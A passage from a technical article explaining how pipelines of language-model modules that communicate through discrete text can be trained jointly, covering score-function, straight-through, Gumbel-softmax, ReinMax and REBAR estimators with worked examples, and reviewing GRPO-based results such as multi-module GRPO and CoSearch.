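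Their first theorem gives the gradient for any weight $\theta$ in the graph:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c c\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_w \nabla_\theta\log p(w)\,Q_w+\sum_c\nabla_\theta\, c\Big]$$

The first sum covers each random node $w$ that the weight can affect without going through another random node. Each such node contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by $Q_w$, the total cost downstream of it. The second sum covers costs that the weight affects through smooth steps alone, where ordinary backpropagation works. A reward is a negative cost, so the formula also holds for rewards.

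In the query-writer pipeline, let $\theta$ be the writer's weights and $\phi$ the reader's. The writer draws a query $q$ for a question $x$, the search tool returns passages $d$, and the reader draws an answer $y$. If both modules are in training, the theorem gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(q\mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(y\mid x,d)\big]$$

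The search tool has no trainable weights, so it has no term. If the writer sends two queries before the reader answers, the writer's term includes the log-probabilities of both.

The probability of a whole rollout is the probability of the query multiplied by the probability of the answer given the passages. The logarithm turns this product into a sum of separate terms, and the writer's weights appear in only one of them. In effect, each module needs its own message, its own probabilities and the shared reward to train.

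The word "downstream" matters when rewards or costs arise at different points. Suppose the search tool charges a fee that depends on the query. The fee belongs in the writer's term because the query affected it. The search was over before the reader started, so including the fee in the reader's term would add noise without changing its average.

A second theorem in the same paper extends baselines to pipelines by letting the baseline for each random node depend on anything the node doesn't influence. The writer's baseline can therefore depend on the question, while the reader's can also depend on the query and the passages. If the search returned nothing useful, the reader's baseline can be low, so a wrong answer brings only a small penalty.

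These gradients carry information about the other module, even though no derivative passes between them. Suppose the writer sends short and long queries equally often, and the reader answers correctly 80% of the time after short queries and 40% after long ones. The writer's average gradient pushes it towards short queries. If further training raises the reader's success after long queries to 90%, the gradient pushes the writer towards long queries instead. The reader, in turn, trains mostly on the kind of query that the writer sends most often. The two modules therefore adapt to each other, as the layers of a network do under backpropagation, but here the reward alone carries the information.

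The two modules don't need a common trainer. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proves that agents that each follow their own gradient on a shared reward make exactly the same updates as a central optimizer that adjusts them all. The agents have to learn at the same time, but they don't need to know what the others chose. A text message from one module is part of what the next one observes. Two companies could therefore train their modules jointly without exchanging weights or gradients, as long as both received the final grade for each rollout.

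Peshkin and colleagues tested this on a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns both agents 5 points, and a risky one, on which each agent then picks one of two actions. They both earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they differ. Early in training, when the second agent acts at random, the risky route averages 0 points, so the first agent tends to move towards the safe one. But in all ten runs, the agents ended up close to the maximum of 10. The method guarantees only a local optimum, which no small change can improve, and the researchers showed that a single agent can sometimes improve on such a point by making a larger change.

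*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same mathematics to language models. It connected several copies of a small language model that exchanged only text. The shared model stayed frozen, and each copy had its own small set of extra trainable weights. The copies had no assigned roles, such as planner or critic. The only training signal was a reward based on whether the final answer was right. Each copy's update was that reward, minus a baseline, multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the text it generated.

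With three copies, the system scored 56.5% on a set of science questions, compared with 46.0% for a single model trained the same way with the same number of trainable weights. On physics questions it scored 44.1% against 24.5%, and on programming problems 30.5% against 17.7%. The three copies use three times as many model calls per question, but on algebra the system still did better when Lu and colleagues gave the single model an equal number of attempts.

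This experiment shows that a shared reward can train several modules that communicate through text. It is close to the test that would refute the strong barrier argument, but it compares training all three copies with a single model working alone. That test would compare training all three copies with training only one of them inside the same system.

### Why the strong barrier argument fails

The derivation shows that joint optimization does not need the derivative of the final score with respect to whatever passes between the modules, contrary to the first claim of the strong barrier argument. No useful derivative passes through a text message, but the gradient for the modules' weights still exists, and a developer can estimate it without bias. Schulman and colleagues describe random nodes as "blocking" the path from the weights to the reward, but in their theorem this is an advantage,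 because nothing beyond the block has to be differentiable.

The theorem does have conditions, and each rules out some real systems:

- Each module in training has to choose its output at random, and the trainer has to be able to differentiate the log-probability of that choice. A writer that always takes the highest-scoring word doesn't qualify, and neither does a trainable retriever that always returns its top passages. A developer can fix both by having them sample during training. A commercial model that returns only text has to stay frozen, but a hosted service that computes gradients for a model's own weights provides what the estimator needs.
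- The probabilities have to change smoothly with the weights. Every step between a module's weights and its first random choice must therefore be differentiable.
- A small change in the weights must not make a possible message impossible, or an impossible one possible. The 2019 review gives the example of a number drawn evenly between 0 and $\theta$, with the number itself as the reward. The true gradient is ½, but the formula gives −½. A language model normally gives every word some probability, so it meets this condition. Sampling only from the fifty likeliest words can violate it, because words enter and leave that list as the weights change.
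- The messages have to come from the sender as it currently is. Han and Hu point out that large training systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. Developers correct for this by reweighting each sample, but they usually cap the weights to limit the noise. With the cap, adding a constant to every reward can change the average gradient, so a baseline is no longer automatically harmless.

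Programming errors can cause bias even when a system meets all of these conditions. *Storchastic* (van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije, 2021), which presents a software framework for these estimators, notes that programmers often implement the method incorrectly.

If a system satisfies the conditions, its gradient estimate points in the right direction on average. The theorem doesn't establish how many rollouts are needed to find that direction, and the noise grows with the length of the messages and the number of modules. Williams found that REINFORCE was usually very slow even when it succeeded. Lu and colleagues found that on a navigation task their larger systems did worse when trained from scratch, and improved with size only when grown from smaller, already trained systems. The proof therefore doesn't refute the weak version of the barrier argument, which concerns how much training is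 needed.

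## Can a discrete step be trained as if it were smooth?

The score-function estimator reduces everything beyond the sender to a single number, the reward. If the module that receives the message is a neural network, a trainer can get much more information from each rollout by backpropagating through that network.

This works because a language model computes with vectors rather than words. It looks up each word in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every word in its vocabulary. Looking up a word gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the chosen word and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication also works for a list with 0.6 at "heat" and 0.4 at "warmth", which gives a blend of the two words' vectors. The blend can't be written as text, but the receiving model can process it like any other vector.

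The factor $\partial R/\partial q$ therefore exists for a neural receiver, though not for a keyword search engine. Backpropagation returns a slope for every word in the vocabulary, including the words the sender did not choose. In *The Concrete Distribution*, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) call such gradients "rich with counterfactual information".

Only the sender's own choice still lacks a useful slope. The straight-through and Gumbel-softmax methods supply an artificial one. This allows a pathwise gradient, which is computed by differentiating through the output itself, but the artificial slope usually makes the gradient biased.

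### The straight-through estimator

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the simplest version in a 2012 lecture. In the forward pass, the sender chooses a discrete symbol and passes it to the receiver. In the backward pass, the trainer treats that choice as if its output equalled its input, so its slope is 1 and the receiver's slope reaches the sender unchanged.

The name "straight-through" comes from Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They tested the method on a network that classified handwritten digits and had 2,000 on-off switches, each controlling one hidden unit. A penalty kept each switch on about 10% of the time. The straight-through network misclassified 1.39% of the test digits. The same design with the score-function estimator misclassified 1.89%, and the best comparison network, whose switches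 could take intermediate values, misclassified 1.60%. The score-function version also needed a step size 100 times smaller for the switches than for the rest of the network. A biased gradient therefore gave better results than an unbiased one, though only in one small network.

Researchers use the name "straight-through estimator" for two slightly different estimators, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out. One sets the slope of the choice to 1. The other uses the slope of the probability behind the choice, so the backward pass treats the symbol as its average value. Bengio and colleagues tried both and got better results with the first. The calculations below use the second.

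### A gradient with the wrong sign

Suppose a sender with one weight $\theta$ sends $x=1$ with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $x=0$ otherwise. The receiver's loss is

$$f(x)=x^2-1.5x$$

Sending 1 gives a loss of −0.5 and sending 0 gives a loss of 0, so training should make 1 more likely. The average loss is $-0.5p$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $-0.5\,p(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$ this is −0.045, so gradient descent correctly raises $\theta$.

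The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at whichever message the sender sent. That slope is $2x-1.5$, which is 0.5 at $x=1$ and −1.5 at $x=0$. The average estimate is

$$0.09\times\big(0.9\times0.5+0.1\times(-1.5)\big)=+0.027$$

The sign is wrong, so training makes the better message less likely. Setting the slope of the choice to 1 removes the factor 0.09 and gives +0.3, which still has the wrong sign.

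The loss falls from 0 at $x=0$ to its lowest point at $x=0.75$, then rises to −0.5 at $x=1$. At $x=1$, a slightly smaller $x$ would reduce the loss, but the sender can't send 0.99. Training on these gradients pushes $p$ down until it reaches 0.75, where the two slopes cancel. The average loss then stays at −0.375 instead of approaching −0.5, because training has in effect found the lowest point on the curve, which the sender can't send.

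Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the bias but wrote that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer. The example has a single unit, so their claim needs a further condition. It holds if, for instance, the loss only rises or only falls between the two messages. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give a similar rule of thumb in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*: the bias is low if everything downstream is close to linear, and can be substantial otherwise.

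The true gradient depends on the difference between $f(1)$ and $f(0)$, which equals the area under the slope curve between 0 and 1. The straight-through estimator approximates this area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end. ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the slopes at both ends, as the trapezium rule does. In the example, the average slope is $(0.5-1.5)/2=-0.5$, and multiplying by 0.09 gives −0.045, the exact gradient.

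ReinMax still sends only one message per rollout, so it has to recover this average over many rollouts. Applying its formula to the example gives these estimates:

| Estimator | When $x=1$ | When $x=0$ | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.045 | −0.135 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| ReinMax | 0.025 | −0.675 | −0.045 | 0.210 |

ReinMax's gradient estimate also points in the wrong direction nine times out of ten. A large correction the rest of the time makes the average right, but the estimates have almost four times the scatter.

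In a case this small, the score-function estimator would do better than the other two, with the correct average and a standard deviation of 0.015. But if every loss were 10 points higher, its standard deviation would rise to about 3 unless the trainer subtracted a baseline. The other two estimates would stay the same, because adding a constant to the loss does not change its slope.

Averaging the slopes at the two ends is exact for a quadratic loss but not for every loss. For example, the curve $f(x)=2x^3-3x^2$ falls from 0 at $x=0$ to −1 at $x=1$ but is flat at both points. At $p=0.9$ the true gradient is −0.09, but both methods return exactly zero.

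### Adding noise before the choice

Maddison, Mnih and Teh found a way to separate the randomness from the choice, as did Jang, Gu and Poole at about the same time. Both groups started from the Gumbel-max trick. For each word, the trick draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes $G=-\log(-\log U)$, and adds $G$ to the word's score. It then picks the word with the largest total. Because $G$ follows a Gumbel distribution, each word is picked with the same probability as in ordinary sampling.

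The noise does not depend on the sender's weights, so the only remaining obstacle is picking the largest total, which has no useful derivative. Maddison and colleagues replaced that step with a softmax, a formula that turns totals into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\big((s_k+G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((s_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of word $k$, $w_k$ is its share of the blend, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose "heat" scores 2.0 and "warmth" 1.5, as before, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.4, for totals of 2.1 and 1.9. At a temperature of 1, the message is 55% "heat" and 45% "warmth". At 0.1 it is 88% and 12%, and at 0.01 it is almost entirely "heat".

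Every step from the sender's weights to the blend is now differentiable. A trainer can pass the blend to the receiver during training and switch to real words afterwards. Alternatively, the trainer can use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, in which the receiver gets the real word in the forward pass and the backward pass uses the slope of the blend.

The temperature trades bias against variance. Suppose the reward is simply the share of "heat" in the message. With real words, the average reward is the probability of "heat", and its slope with respect to the score of "heat" is 0.235. The Gumbel-softmax estimates of that slope are as follows:

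| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.235 | 1.97 |

At a temperature of 1, the blend changes gradually with the score for any noise draw, so the estimates are close together. But they describe a smoothed version of the system, and their average is 31% too small. At 0.01, the average is right, but the softmax is almost a step function. Its slope is close to zero unless the two totals nearly tie, when it can reach 25. About 2% of the draws supply 98% of the average, so a trainer who takes a few samples will usually get estimates near zero, with an occasional very large one.

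Bias can also build up along a chain of choices. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues simulated a walker that steps up with probability 0.4 and down otherwise, and estimated how its average position depends on that probability. At a temperature of 1, the estimates clustered tightly but drifted further from the truth over 50 steps. At 0.1, they averaged close to the truth but varied widely, and 0.5 was a good compromise. A sentence is also a chain of choices, since each word affects the ones after it.

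Maddison and colleagues compared their method with VIMCO, a strong score-function method that uses several samples at once, on tasks with images of digits and handwritten characters. Each method did better in some of the comparisons. Maddison and colleagues also advise adding up all the possible messages exactly when there is enough computing power, because they say this is always better than either kind of estimate.

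### Reducing the noise and removing the bias

In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured the trade-off on a variational autoencoder. One network turns an image of a handwritten digit into a few discrete symbols, and another reconstructs the image from them. The two networks are trained jointly, with the symbols as the discrete interface between them.

In their smallest model, the message had four symbols with eight options each. After 50 passes through the training data, they held the images fixed and drew 1,024 messages at a temperature of 1.3. The gradient estimates had a standard deviation of 7.400 with ReinMax and 2.733 with straight-through. They traced the difference to a term in ReinMax that computes the slope of the choice at a point that changes with each drawn symbol. Replacing the drawn symbol in that term with the most likely one cut the standard deviation to 2.873 but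 added too much bias for training.

Their first remedy, ReinMax-Rao, replaces the noisy term with an estimate from Gumbel-Rao, a method that Paulus and colleagues published in 2021. Gumbel-Rao draws the symbol first, then draws several sets of Gumbel noise that would all have produced that symbol, and averages the resulting slopes. In theory, this estimate has the same average as straight-through Gumbel-softmax with less scatter, though it takes about three times as long. The second remedy, ReinMax-CV, uses a control variate, of which a baseline is a simple example. It subtracts a related noisy quantity and adds back an estimate of that quantity's average.

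The final losses on test images, where lower is better, were as follows in three of their six settings:

| Estimator | 4 symbols, 8 options | 8 symbols, 64 options | 30 symbols, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 115.45 | 136.45 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 106.03 | 101.74 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 103.35 | 100.80 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 102.76 | 101.01 |
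| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 102.96 | 100.49 |

Plain straight-through came last in all six settings, far behind ReinMax in each, although its gradients were much less noisy than ReinMax's. Bias did more damage than noise on this task, so low variance is not enough by itself. The two remedies improved on ReinMax in most settings, but usually by less than one point. Wang and Bui suggest that low bias matters more in simple problems and low variance in complex ones.

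REBAR, which Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes the bias altogether by combining the score-function estimator with Gumbel-softmax. Let $m$ be the real message, $\bar m$ the Gumbel-softmax blend, and $\tilde m$ another blend, drawn with fresh noise that would have produced the same message $m$. The estimate is

$$\big[f(m)-\eta f(\tilde m)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m)+\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\bar m)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\tilde m)$$

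With $\eta=0$, only the score-function estimator remains. With $\eta=1$, the first term uses only the difference between the loss for the real message and the loss for a blend. If the blend resembles the message, that difference is small and the term adds little noise. The last two terms are pathwise gradients that, on average, restore exactly what the subtraction removed. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed $\eta$, and a poor blend makes it noisier but does not bias it. However, the receiver has to process three inputs per rollout instead of one, and two of them are blends.

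Another unbiased method, *MuProp* (2015), significantly outperformed straight-through on certain tasks, though its inventors also found that straight-through works well in practice.

Quera-Bofarull and colleagues describe a different approach, smoothed perturbation analysis, which compares real messages and needs no blend. It finds another message that a tiny change in the probabilities could have produced, then runs the rest of the program on that message too. In the example with $f(x)=x^2-1.5x$, the trainer would rerun the receiver with $x=1$ whenever the sender sent 0, find that the loss changes by −0.5, and multiply that change by $1/(1-p)=10$. The sender sends 0 in a tenth of the rollouts, so the average slope with respect to $p$ is −0.5, which is correct. With $k$ random choices, there are $2^k-1$ combinations of possible changes. The available software keeps one alternative at random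 for each choice, which preserves the average but can add a lot of noise. Averaging over the alternatives at each choice reduces the noise and, for a choice between two messages, recovers the straight-through estimator.

### From signalling agents to shared codes

Researchers applied these ideas to communication between modules well before language models became common. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster et al., 2016) compared two ways for agents to develop a signalling code. In the first, RIAL, an agent learns the value of sending a message by trial and error, as it does for its other actions. The agents can share weights, but no gradient passes between them. In the second, DIAL, a direct connection replaces the message during training, and the receiver's error flows back through it to the sender.

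*Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how DIAL trains with continuous messages and then switches to discrete ones. During training, the sender produces a real number, the system adds random noise, and a smooth curve maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the system sends 1 if the sender's number is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise makes numbers close to zero unreliable, so training encourages the sender to produce numbers further from zero, whose messages change little when rounded to 0 or 1.

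DIAL's richer feedback helps agents find a code from fewer examples. DIAL also scales better to large vocabularies because it can encode messages in binary, while RIAL needs a separate output for every possible message. For 1,000 messages, DIAL needs 10 outputs and RIAL needs 1,000.

Havrylov and Titov made a closer comparison in 2017, training a pair of agents with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and with REINFORCE. One agent described a picture with a sequence of discrete symbols, and the other used the description to pick the picture out from a set. The agents started with no shared language. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax converged much faster and led to more successful communication. Unlike DIAL's agents, these agents exchanged discrete symbols during training as well as afterwards.

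Sending real symbols in the forward pass can make a large difference. In *GeoMotionGPT*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn recordings of human movement into codes from a set of 512, and another to reconstruct the movement from the codes. With straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the final reconstruction loss was 0.3589 and all 512 codes were used. When they passed blends of codes forward, the loss first fell to 0.2991, then climbed to 0.9908, and 323 codes ended up unused. They attribute this to the mismatch between the blends used in training and the single codes used after training.

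The estimator was decisive for that design, but not for movement codes in general. An older way of learning the codes also kept all 512 in use and reconstructed movements more accurately, with a loss of 0.2421. Ye and colleagues preferred their own method because it let them shape the codes for a language model, which then learned to describe the movements. They trained that model in a separate stage, so no gradient from its descriptions reached the network that chose the codes.

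Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, left out the noise. Their image generator outputs probabilities for a grid of discrete image codes. At each position, they averaged the vectors of all the codes, weighted by probability, and passed this "soft embedding" to the next network. Gradients from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones could then flow back into the generator. On a standard test of image quality, where lower is better, the score improved from 2.89 to 1.56. In a text-to-image system, gradients from networks that rate finished images raised a prompt-following score from 0.42 to 0.51.

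They argue that straight-through Gumbel-softmax remains biased even as the temperature approaches zero, unless the sender is certain of its choice, but this is true only for some receivers. With two possible messages, the estimator's average approaches the same value as ReinMax's, so the bias disappears for a linear or quadratic loss. It remains for a loss that is flat at both ends, such as $2x^3-3x^2$.

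Soft embeddings can also give the wrong gradient when their loss is nearly right. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss for the averaged message is close to the true average loss if the sender is nearly certain, but training depends on the gradient, which the proof does not cover. In the example with $f(x)=x^2-1.5x$, a sender that chooses 1 with probability 0.99 has a true average loss of −0.495, and the averaged message gives −0.505. The true gradient is about −0.0050, while the soft-embedding gradient is +0.0048. Their image results suggest that real receivers rarely cause this problem, but the proof does not rule it out.

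Good results with images also don't automatically carry over to text. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues point out that a picture usually looks much the same if a few of its codes are slightly wrong, whereas a small change to a sentence can make it ungrammatical or meaningless. They are discussing generators that choose all their words at once, but the point also applies to a blend of two words. The average of the vectors for "heat" and "warmth" may work well enough as a message, but the average of those for "increase" and "decrease" may not mean anything useful to the receiver.

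### What the receiver has to provide

Unlike the score-function estimator, straight-through and Gumbel-softmax need gradients from the receiver, so every step between the message and the loss must be differentiable. In the query-writer pipeline, they can't train the writer through a keyword search engine, even if the writer's choice of words is made smooth. They also need a differentiable loss, such as the negative log-probability of the correct answer. If the reader instead samples an answer and a grader scores it 1 or 0, the answer is another discrete step.

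The trainer also has to run backpropagation through the receiver and collect the gradient at its input, although the receiver's weights can stay frozen, as those of several networks in Soft-Di[M]O did. A commercial model that returns only text does not allow this, nor does a service that computes gradients only for a hosted model's weights. If two companies trained their modules together this way, the receiver's owner would have to send back detailed information about how its model responds to every word, rather than only grades.

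The two vocabularies have to match as well. The sender produces a list of probabilities, one for each item in its vocabulary, and the receiver's embedding table has one row for each item in its own. If both models use the same vocabulary in the same order, the trainer can multiply the list by the table. Models from different developers often split text differently, so one may treat "warmth" as a single item while another divides it into "warm" and "th". The list and the table then differ in length, and the positions in the message no longer line up. Converting the message to text and splitting it again would fix the mismatch in the forward pass but remove the slope needed for training.

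A choice between tools can also be made smooth, but this can take a lot of computation. To differentiate through a program that picks one of several branches, Quera-Bofarull and colleagues describe running every branch and averaging the results, weighted by a softmax. The computation grows with the number of branches and multiplies when one choice leads to another. The method also requires results that can be averaged, so it works for price estimates but not for web pages.

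These conditions exclude many commercial pipelines, but a developer who runs two copies of the same open-weight model meets all of them. That developer can choose to pass gradients between the copies during training and still have them exchange ordinary English when people use the system. If the developer sends blends of words forward during training, those messages aren't text, and a log of the most likely words would omit part of what the receiver got.

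## How are pipelines of language models trained on their final result?

The score-function estimator can train a query writer even through a keyword search engine or a rented model. Its most popular form for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard way to train agents.

### GRPO on a group of four

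GRPO runs the system several times on the same input, scores each result, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for run $i$ and $G$ is the number of runs. The advantage $A_i$ replaces the reward in the score-function estimator, and the group average is the baseline.

Suppose the query-writer system answers the question about warm cities four times and receives grades of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each run's advantage is its grade minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the words in the two successful runs more likely and the words in the two failed runs less likely. With grades of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the single success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.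 If all four runs failed, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to training.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts different tasks on the same scale. Rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 11 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. It also changes how much each question counts. In a large group, GRPO in effect divides a question's gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the system's success rate on that question. This is 0.5 when the system succeeds half the time and about 0.22 when it succeeds 5% of the time. Compared with training on the plain average grade, this increases the harder question's weight relative to the easier one by a factor of 2.3.

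Developers often take several training steps on the same batch of runs, so the model soon differs from the one that wrote the text. GRPO therefore limits how far each word's probability can move. For a word with probability $p_{\text{old}}$ when the model wrote it and $p_{\text{new}}$ now, let $\rho=p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$. Training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

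Before the first step, $\rho$ is 1 and the gradient of this expression equals the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a word from a successful run starts with a probability of 0.30, raising that probability stops increasing the expression once it reaches 0.36. Most versions also add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference copy of the model.

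### Several modules and one grade

GRPO was originally designed for a single model writing a single reply. In a pipeline, ordinary program code decides which module to call next and what to pass to it. Each run contains several calls with different prompts, and some runs contain more calls than others. Ziems and colleagues extended GRPO to these pipelines and called the result multi-module GRPO.

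Training on one input works as follows:

1. Run the whole program several times. Ziems and colleagues used 12 runs.
2. Grade each final output.
3. Sort the calls into groups by module and order, so that all the first calls to the query writer form one group and all the second calls form another.
4. Give each call the grade of the run it came from, calculate advantages within each group, and update the weights of the module that made the call.

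If some runs lack a particular call, the software can fill the gap by repeating other members of the group.

This way of grouping can hide useful information. Suppose the program searches again only when the first search returns too little, and the four runs turn out like this:

| Run | Grade | Advantage of first query | Advantage of second query | Advantage of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
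| 2 | 0 | −1 | no second query | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | no second query | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Both runs with a second query succeeded, but the method compares those queries only with each other. Their grades are equal, so their advantages are zero.

Another method compares whole runs and gives every word in a run the same advantage, so both second queries would get +1. Ziems and colleagues tried this on one task with one model and scored 75.3, compared with 71.0 for the original grouping. They also changed the loss and tuned the group and batch sizes, so the grouping may not explain the difference.

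The calls in a group can also have different inputs. Ordinary GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, but here each second query follows a different first search. A good second query may score poorly because the first search was poor.

### Results on three tasks

Ziems and colleagues tested the method with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about eight billion weights. In one task, Banking77, the model sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories. They included this task as a check, because it has only one module and the method therefore reduces to ordinary GRPO.

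HoVer starts with a claim that draws on several Wikipedia articles. For four rounds, one module writes search queries and another takes notes on the results. The score measures how many of the relevant articles appear among up to 100 returned passages. The remaining task, PAPILLON, involves keeping private information from an outside model.

They compared each untrained program with the same program after multi-module GRPO, after automatic prompt optimization with a method called MIPROv2, and after both, with the prompts optimized first. The scores are averages over three repetitions:

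| Method | Banking77, Llama | Banking77, Qwen | PAPILLON, Llama | PAPILLON, Qwen | HoVer, Llama | HoVer, Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.4 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| Prompts only | 59.4 | 65.9 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Weights only | 63.7 | 64.9 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 60.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Prompts, then weights | 63.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 73.4 |

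The headline relative gains are 7% (4.9 points) for training the weights and 11% (7.1 points) for doing both. Without Banking77, which provides no evidence about joint training, the gains rise to about 6.0 and 8.2 points.

Individual results vary a lot around the averages. On HoVer, training the weights raised Qwen's score by 10.4 points but Llama's by only 0.7, well within the variation between repetitions. Training raised Llama's score more, from 63.4 to 68.3, when its prompts had already been optimized. Ziems and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the first runs, and that better prompts produce more successes to learn from. This fits how GRPO works, since a group of runs with equal scores has no effect on the weights.

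Training the weights took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 AI processors, while prompt optimization took 1.4 hours on one. Training the weights therefore used about 27 times as much processor time, but its average score was only 1.2 points higher. With 750 training steps, four inputs per step and 12 runs per input, each program ran 36,000 times, though the largest training set had only 500 examples.

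A few HoVer runs suggest how the modules improved. For one claim about an actor in a web series, the untrained query writer wrote a full-sentence question that retrieved none of the three relevant articles. After training, it wrote "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe", which retrieved all three. On another claim, the untrained note-taker recorded an unconfirmed detail as fact, while the trained one noted that the search results did not mention it, so the query writer could then look for what was missing. Ziems and colleagues picked these examples from cases where training had helped, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

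### Training around an outside model

PAPILLON shows how a pipeline can be trained on its final result even when one step uses a commercial model. A user might ask for help with an email that contains names and medical details. A small local model rewrites the request without the private information and sends it to a stronger outside model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The local model then uses the reply to write the final response. A large language model judges the quality of the response and how much private information leaked.

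Multi-module GRPO trained both local steps while OpenAI's external model stayed frozen and supplied only text replies. The score rose from 76.2 to 83.9 with Llama and from 78.3 to 83.3 with Qwen.

The published score combines leaks and response quality. Leaks depend only on what the local model sends, while response quality also depends on what the outside model, GPT-4.1 mini, does with the rewritten request. The combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

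In all of these experiments, the trained modules shared one adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. A gradient from a query therefore also changed the module that took notes. The gains could partly come from one model getting better at the task in general, rather than from two modules adapting to each other. Ziems and colleagues didn't test separate weights, though their software allows them. They also didn't run a version that trained only one of the modules.

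### Separate weights around a search tool

Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *CoSearch*, training two language models with separate weights. One, the agent, reasons about a question and writes search queries. A fixed search tool returns 50 passages for each query, and the other model, the ranker, picks the best five and ranks them. The agent reads those five and either searches again or answers.

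Applying GRPO to the ranker was difficult because the ranker's input depends on the agent's query, which differs from run to run. Trying several rankings for each query and finishing every resulting run would quickly become impossible. With eight starting runs, six searches per run and four rankings per search, a single question would require 8 × 4⁶ = 32,768 runs. Zeng, Collins and colleagues instead grouped queries that shared most of their words and reused the runs they already had. Without this grouping, the final score fell from 0.568 to 0.549.

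They also gave the ranker a second reward for placing passages that contained the correct answer near the top. The table shows the effect of different ways of training it, with the agent trained in every case. The scores measure the overlap between the words in the system's answer and those in the correct one, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Ranker | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.546 |
| Trained in advance to judge relevance, then frozen | 0.553 |
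| Trained alongside the agent, on the final answer only | 0.552 |
| Trained alongside the agent, on relevance only | 0.560 |
| Trained alongside the agent, on both | 0.568 |
| Trained on both, but sharing its weights with the agent | 0.559 |

Training both models scored 0.568, compared with 0.553 for training only the agent. If the strong barrier argument were right, training both should not have helped, since the models have separate weights and no gradient passes between them. Separate weights also did better than shared ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on merging the modules into one model.

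The gain is small, however, and only part of it comes from the final-answer reward. Adding that reward to the relevance reward raised the score by 0.008. A ranker trained on the final-answer reward alone did no better than a frozen one, so the improvement depended on the relevance reward, which is closer to the ranker's own work. The final answer gives the ranker a very noisy signal because the agent may answer correctly after a bad ranking, if it already knows the facts, or wrongly after a good one.

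*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, with three modules trained around a fixed search tool. One splits a question into simpler ones, another selects useful passages from the search results, and the last writes the answer. All three received a reward of up to 1 for the final answer, minus penalties for faults such as asking more than four sub-questions (0.5) or selecting the same passage twice (1). The training method, a multi-agent version of the PPO algorithm, used a second model to predict the reward instead of comparing runs within a group.

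After the modules had learned their individual tasks from examples, joint training raised the answer score from 44.69 to 48.29 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and from 46.71 to 48.59 on AmbigQA, whose questions are usually simpler. Chen and colleagues suggest that separately trained modules are more likely to work badly together on more complex questions.

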